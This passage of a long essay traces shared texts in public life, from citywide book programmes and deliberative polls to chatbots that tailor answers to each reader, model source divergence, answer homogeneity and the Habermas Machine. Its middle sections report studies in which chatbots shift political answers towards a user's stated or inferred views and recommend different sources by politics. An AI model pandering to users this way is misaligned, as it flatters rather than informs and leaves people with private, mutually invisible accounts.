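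These programmes avoid the objection about compulsion because anyone may ignore the book, but organisers still have to agree on which book to choose. In 2002 organisers in New York could not agree and split between James McBride's memoir *The Color of Water* and Chang-rae Lee's novel *Native Speaker*. The critic Harold Bloom disliked the idea of such programmes, and compared it to everybody going out to eat chicken nuggets at once. Mill might have agreed with him, although reading one shared novel a year leaves time for other books.

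Because the programmes are voluntary, they also reach few people. If 5% of a city's adults read the chosen book, the chance that two adults picked at random have both read it is one in 400. Danielle Fuller and DeNel Rehberg Sedo, who studied such events in Britain, Canada and the United States, reported in 2013 that the events mostly attracted people who already read a great deal, many of them well-educated women.

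Libraries can count loans and attendance, and participants often say they enjoyed meeting people they would not otherwise have met. But the people who attend want to meet others, and the events offer conversation, and often a chance to meet the author, as well as a book. To find out what the common book adds, a library would have to compare these participants with similar people who came to talk about whatever each had been reading.

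### A briefing that everyone has read

The evidence for deliberative polls is better because the organisers choose citizens at random to take part. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the method and first ran it in Manchester in 1994. Participants answer a survey and receive a booklet with the main arguments for and against each proposal. They then spend a weekend in small groups with moderators, agree on questions to ask experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again. The booklet is a common text in the full sense, since everyone has the same words and knows that the others do.

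America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. Advisers from both parties had vetted their briefing booklet. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys at home. Participants moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided the parties furthest. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government savings account for every newborn, fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also became more than ten points warmer towards the other on a scale from 0 to 100. Fishkin and his colleagues reported that participants voted differently from the control group a year later, apparently because the weekend had made them more engaged in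 politics.

In Sunstein's Colorado experiment, by contrast, groups of like-minded people became more extreme after talking. The Dallas groups were politically mixed and also had moderators, experts and a booklet, so comparing the two studies cannot show which of these made the difference.

The control group doesn't help with this, because its members got none of these things, nor the free trip or the television attention. Two other studies separated some of the parts. At a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002, everyone discussed both the local airport and a plan for towns to share tax revenue, but half discussed the airport first and half the tax. The organisers surveyed people between the two discussions, so they could compare those who had already talked about a subject with those who had only prepared for it. Talking changed opinions a lot on the tax, which few people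 had thought about before, and little on the airport. By contrast, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that members of an Australian citizens' jury on a disputed rainforest road changed their minds more while learning about the road than in the formal discussion that followed. But there were only about a dozen jurors, and the learning included a site visit and talks from witnesses as well as reading.

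The studies disagree about how much discussion adds beyond information alone, and neither tested whether it matters that everyone reads the same information in the same words. The booklet may have helped in Dallas because it was accurate and covered both sides, in which case four different booklets of equal quality would have worked as well. Or it may have helped because participants could point to a page that everyone in the group had read. Researchers have since had AI draft statements for groups to consider, which makes common texts much cheaper to produce but doesn't show whether sharing the same text matters. An experiment could test this by giving half the small groups one booklet and giving each member of the other groups the same facts and arguments in a differently worded version.

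## 2022 to 2026: Text written for one reader

A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a different booklet for every participant in a deliberative poll within minutes. This would once have taken hundreds of writers. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 1.2 billion users a week. It also cites a Pew survey in which 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information. Two users can ask about the same council report on the same afternoon and get answers that draw on the same page but have no sentence in common.

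### Which differences get in the way of an argument

Suppose both neighbours ask a chatbot about the council's report on the swimming pool. Their answers can differ in at least seven ways.

| What differs | Example | Can they still argue about the pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | His is in English and hers in Polish | Yes, if the translation is accurate |
| Length | His fills three pages and hers three lines | Only about the points that the short answer keeps |
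| Difficulty | His explains how the council priced the boiler, and hers mentions only that it is worn out | Yes, but she is in no position to question the price |
| Tone | His is dry and hers is indignant | Yes, though they may disagree about how much it matters |
| Selection | His covers the repair bill and hers the jobs at risk | Yes, once each has told the other what is missing |
| Emphasis | Both cover the bill and the jobs, in a different order | Yes, but neither can see why the other weighs them differently |
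| Factual claims | His puts the bill at two million and hers at 200,000 | Not usefully, until they check the report |

Neighbours who compare two million with 200,000 can see at once that something is wrong. A difference in emphasis looks less serious, but it gives them no error to correct. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports an experiment in which people read summaries that the model GPT-4o had written with a liberal or a conservative slant. The liberal summaries moved readers of every political group to the left, while the conservative ones had a measurable effect only on conservatives. The effects were small, about the distance from a moderate position to a somewhat liberal one, but readers had no second version to compare with their own.

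Shortening a report to a three-line answer means choosing which small part of it to keep, and that choice may depend on the information the software has about the reader.

Models can give people different facts even when nobody asks for personalised answers. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a study of questions with a single right answer, reports that models can answer wrongly when people mention who they are. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tests whether a model gives the same facts to people with different backgrounds, but not whether those facts are true. Lippmann's islanders would have passed this test, because they all wrongly believed that Europe was at peace.

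### Answers that nobody else can see

A chatbot's answer meets Warner's conditions for a public poorly, because normally only the user sees it. She may learn a lot from it about her council's finances, for example, and she can argue with it, but her neighbours don't find out what she thinks. Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) adds that she cannot see how the software has tailored the answer to her.

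This privacy comes from how people use chatbots, and software can also write for a public. On X, people publicly ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, they do so thousands of times a day, about anything from the mark-up on refrigerant to a basketball player's remarks after a game. Grok's reply appears under the post, where strangers can read, quote and dispute it, which meets Warner's conditions much better than a private chat does.

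When journalists warn that AI will destroy shared reality, they often mean fakes. The Argument quotes one such warning, which Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic gave in 2024 after a scandal over an edited photograph of the Princess of Wales's family. But a fake picture that millions of people see is a common text, and anyone who spots the editing can show the rest. Other people don't see a text tailored to one reader, so they can't point out what is wrong with it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that users of social media at least share a platform, whereas each person might soon deal with an AI fitted to her own views, in "a more radical individualization of media experience". Experts at the workshops that *Generative AI and News Consumption* (2025) describes had a more familiar worry. One imagined people who exclude politics from their news or get only sports news, like Sunstein's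 football fan, who didn't need a language model to do so.

### Questions that no common text could answer

The case for tailoring text to one reader is strongest where a shared article would be no use. Kotran's father takes medicines for diabetes and high blood pressure. A patient like him might have to check the ingredients of four products against two conditions and three prescriptions to choose a cold remedy. Kotran asked the chatbot Claude such a question and showed the answer to an emergency physician, who thought it sounded reasonable. A newspaper could not print an answer that specific, and people who ask for one don't give up anything they used to share with their neighbours.

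Personal answers can also help with some political questions. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) mentions the long information packs that California sends to voters, who may prefer to ask a chatbot about one item on their own ballot. A chatbot may also give someone who reads little English, or who can't follow the council's prose, their first usable account of a subject that other people are already discussing.

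Yu and colleagues accept that tailoring can make news more relevant and accessible but can also fragment what the public knows. Which happens depends largely on what the tailored text replaces. If a subscriber used to read the local paper's story about the pool and now reads her own version of it, the town has lost a shared text. But a quarter of people hardly follow the news, and for them a tailored answer about the pool would replace nothing. In the Washington Post's search experiment, AI answers increased what readers had in common. This is some evidence that tailoring need not fragment public knowledge, though only among people who had already come to the paper.

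### The argument that chatbots bring people together

In 2026 several writers argued that chatbots would bring people's beliefs closer together. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes diverging media, which give people more varied accounts of the world, from converging media, which make those accounts more alike. He classes the printing press and social media as diverging, and network television and chatbots as converging. He includes chatbots because companies train them on much the same text and they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies context.

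Matthews's example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer shot in her car in Minneapolis. People arguing about the video on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the officer over. Grok answered that she had not, although Elon Musk owns it and many readers sided with the officer. Matthews says that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini give similar answers.

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks the accounts that language models give different readers will converge on expert opinion, though he calls this thesis highly speculative, according to the news site Hvylya. In an essay quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he writes that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models are a "technocratising force" that moves it back. Hvylya also reports that Williams compares the models to the bureaus of experts that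 Lippmann proposed in 1922. Lippmann intended those bureaus mainly for decision-makers, whereas ordinary people consult language models themselves.

Eric Levitz adds an economic reason in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). Social media companies profit from whatever holds attention, but AI companies have an incentive to be accurate. Kotran explains that AI companies' most important customers are businesses, and that a lawyer or banker will not pay for a model that gets things wrong. Levitz also cites evidence that chatbots have talked people out of false beliefs. Timoneda mentions one such experiment, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%.

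Levitz and Matthews both concede that a consensus can be wrong. Levitz says that the consensus of the network era helped the American government wage a war based on lies. Matthews recalls that the head of CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South.

### What twenty per cent can show

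John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to quantify the thesis. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), describes his method. Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions taken from surveys, and let them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the original opinion and 20% of the chatbot's answer. He concluded that chatbots would nudge people away from extremes and towards the views of experts.

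Suppose one user stands at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, another stands at 8, and the chatbot's answer to both is 5. The first moves to 2.6 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5) and the second to 7.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 4.8. In general,

new gap = 0.8 × gap between the users + 0.2 × gap between the answers they get

The gap therefore shrinks whenever the answers are closer together than the users' opinions. If the chatbot leans towards each user and gives answers of 3 and 7, the gap still falls, to 5.6. It grows only if the answers are further apart than the opinions. Answers of 1 and 9, for example, would widen it to 6.4. Most of this conclusion follows from the formula's assumption that people always move a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's answer.

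Rosen-Birch objects that this fifth has no proper basis. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, whereas chatbots in most conversations have no such instruction. Rosen-Birch also complains that the article ignored sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Under the formula, a model that always agreed would return each user's own opinion and leave the gap unchanged.

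### How answers change with the user's politics

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five chatbots opinionated statements and found that all of them tended to agree, some more than others.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models questions from American opinion surveys. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to 14–43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. The shift to the right was much larger, perhaps because the answers had little room to move the other way. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer a person who revealed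 nothing about themselves would want to hear, and the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

Timoneda's experiment was closer to ordinary use, since survey questions force a choice and few people tell a chatbot their party. In each scripted conversation, an imaginary user chatted about a subject and revealed an opinion along the way, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 7,500 of these conversations with six systems. The table shows the results for abortion and climate change. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. On climate change, 10 represents the scientific consensus.

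| System | Answers on abortion that took a position | Average position on abortion, from lowest to highest user group | Climate answers to strong sceptics | Climate answers to people who strongly accept the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
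| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Few answers, mostly to strong conservatives | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | None | 9.47 | 10.00 |

The systems' answers on climate change largely fit the convergence thesis. Four of the six gave sceptics and believers practically the same answer, while Grok moved towards the sceptics' view and Gemma declined to answer sceptics about half the time. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On abortion, most systems usually refused to take a side, but GPT-5.5 took one that depended on the user. It typically told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise.

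If those two users held views near opposite ends of the scale, GPT-5.5's answers to them were still closer together than their views, so by Burn-Murdoch's formula both users would have moved towards the middle. People's opinions can therefore become more alike even as the texts they read become more different. Neither user would know that the other had received different advice, and if they met, each might believe that the same chatbot agreed with her.

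Models sometimes showed a leaning in a conversation even when they refused to answer a direct question. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but by then it had already responded to each user's opinions. Its last reply before the question averaged 2.9 in conversations with strong conservatives and 6.9 in those with strong liberals.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In simulated conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view 60–90% of the time. They recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing users, and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. This is compatible with Timoneda's findings on settled questions, because a chatbot can keep to the scientific position while sounding less sure of it. All three experiments relied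 mainly on invented users, so these percentages do not show how often chatbots do this in real conversations. *AI Pandering* also searched a collection of real conversations for one part of the pattern, chatbots adopting a user's framing of an issue. Matthews suspects that serious sycophancy affects a minority who have supplied a lot of context, but admits that he doesn't know.

Nobody can settle the matter by looking up the old answers. In conversations that Timoneda happened to save from February 2026, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion. By July, Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Grok 3 is no longer available, so other researchers cannot repeat the test. Historians, by contrast, can still read what the New York Times printed about the Bolsheviks in 1920.

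### What the models read before the Senate elections

Chatbots usually search the web before answering questions about current events, so two people may get different accounts if their chatbots find different pages. Miyazaki and Thompson tested this before the November 2026 American elections. On each of the last 18 days of the campaign, they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, and recorded more than 15,750 answers.

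Most pairs of models had fewer than 10% of their sources in common. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own. Claude relied mostly on news reports, and looked up polls five times as often as it looked up what the candidates stood for (30% of answers against 6%). Each model also cited a different news outlet most often: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. A voter who asked GPT might therefore learn how to vote and what the candidates promised, while a neighbour who asked Claude might learn who was ahead.

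This is evidence against the idea that chatbots are becoming a new network bulletin, but weaker evidence than the 10% figure suggests. Yahoo republishes other organisations' reports, so Claude and GPT may cite different pages that carry the same agency story. Different pages can also support the same facts. Miyazaki and Thompson compared different models, so their figure does not measure how much overlap two users of the same model would see.

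Chatbots can also share a source without becoming any more expert. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Washington Post's tests of how chatbots used the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence them. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from non-profit organisations, but often linked to the site in a second round of tests. Habermas noticed that a few serious newspapers could set the agenda for people who never read them. The Ballot Brief had similar reach through chatbots, but it had no editor and no reputation to protect.

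### Similar answers and Mill's fear

Mill thought that people who read the same things would become alike. If hundreds of millions of people now ask three or four models their questions, they might become alike without reading the same text. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, expects chatbots to restore some of the consensus of the network era, but warns that they may also produce groupthink, because models favour conventional wisdom over minority views.

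The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found many rare ideas and one dominant one, the river, which appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. At that rate, two people who each asked for a metaphor about time would both get a river in about 65% of cases (0.805 × 0.805).

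Schaeffer and colleagues also found that answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried, and that models gave more varied answers when the prompt encouraged variety. Nobody had asked a comparable group of people for metaphors about time. Their answers might not have been much more varied, since poets have compared time to a river for more than two thousand years.

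Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 models requests about 155 topics, sorted the answers into 70 million claims, and measured variety by the effective number of claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4, while one that makes one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% each scores about 1.8. Newer models scored higher than those of three years earlier, but all scored lower than the first 40 pages of a Google search. The gap was nearly 19% for the most varied system, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026). Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models often reduce a large range of valid answers to a few standard ones.

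However, hardly anyone reads 40 pages of search results. Someone who would have opened only the top two might find more claims in a chatbot's answer than in those pages. The danger is that users of one model may all know the same things, whereas searchers who open different pages learn different things. Those users would then gain nothing by taking a majority vote, like Condorcet's voters who all followed one article.

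Wright and colleagues also found that, on subjects specific to one country, the models' output matched the English Wikipedia better than the one in the local language. Someone who asks in her own language about her own country's history may therefore get the version that English speakers know.

A few models could restore part of the uniformity that Mill feared, mainly in the facts and ideas that come to mind first. They are less likely to restore it in politics, where their answers vary with the user and their sources vary with the company. The result could combine the drawbacks of both sides of the dispute, leaving people with fewer ideas between them, as Mill complained, and still no text that they could all point to.

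### A statement written for a group

Software can also use many people's opinions to write one text for all of them. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a system, the Habermas Machine, in an experiment with 5,734 participants in Britain, published in *Science* in 2024.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

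1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the best drafts.
5. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

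The whole procedure took about 15 minutes per question. The system's voting method favours statements that most people can accept, even if few love them. Suppose three residents are choosing between "close the pool", "repair it if a second surveyor confirms the price" and "repair it whatever it costs". One ranks them in that order, one ranks them in reverse, and the third ranks conditional repair first and closure last. Conditional repair then beats each of the other options by two votes to one, although it was only one resident's first choice.

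Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants whom the researchers paid to write good statements, so the result does not show that the software is better than professional mediators. Groups were less divided after the procedure, and the researchers found similar results with a representative sample of the British public. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight.

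The winning statement is a common text in the full sense, like the booklet in a deliberative poll. Everyone's opinion went into it, so at least within the group it avoids the usual objection that common texts belong to the powerful. But Habermas wanted citizens to give reasons and answer them, whereas here the members never speak to one another. Each person writes to a machine that looks for wording most of them will approve. The group may have found real common ground, or only a statement vague enough for everyone to accept, and approval ratings cannot fully distinguish the two.

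Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not manage live discussion, which they assume will happen elsewhere. They also worry that people cannot see how a language model reached its statement, which conflicts with democratic openness, and they want designers to build explicit rules of fairness into the system and keep checking them. They are most hopeful about scale. James Fishkin argued that it is hard to combine equal influence, wide participation and serious thought, since elections sacrifice serious thought and his own deliberative polls sacrifice wide participation. A machine that can process a million opinions might ease this conflict, though most of those people would then read a summary instead of arguing with anyone. *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the whole emphasis on organised deliberation and argues that researchers should study how AI affects the lasting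 publics through which people already act together.

### Talking about the news together

In *Newsroom AI agents should help people talk about the news*, Kwong (2026) criticises publishers for designing news for solitary users, although people make sense of it at the dinner table and in group chats. Kwong predicts that in 2027 newsrooms will put AI agents into their discussion forums. An agent might suggest a question, recall what somebody argued last month, or pass on a subject for reporters to investigate. The whole group can see what the agent writes there, unlike a private answer.

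Kwong's model is Canada's Farm Radio Forum, which ran from 1941 to 1965. Every week the organisers sent a discussion guide to about 1,600 groups of rural listeners. Each group had a convener and a secretary, who reported what members said, and the following week's programme included some of the reports. The forum gave people a common text, a conversation and a public reply, much as the *Spectator* had done with its readers' letters. Kwong fears that general-purpose assistants will reach the group chats first and push aside the friend who likes explaining things. No study has yet compared groups that talk about the news with and without such an agent.

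Few people have asked for news that software tailors to them. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 markets, 27% were interested in AI summaries of the news, 24% in translations, 21% in better recommendations and 18% in a chatbot that answers questions about the news. Younger people used chatbots for news more often, with 15% of those under 25 doing so each week, compared with 7% of everyone surveyed. Of the four options, translation does the least harm to a shared argument. A summary can do more if it leaves out a fact that the argument depends on, such as the price of a boiler.
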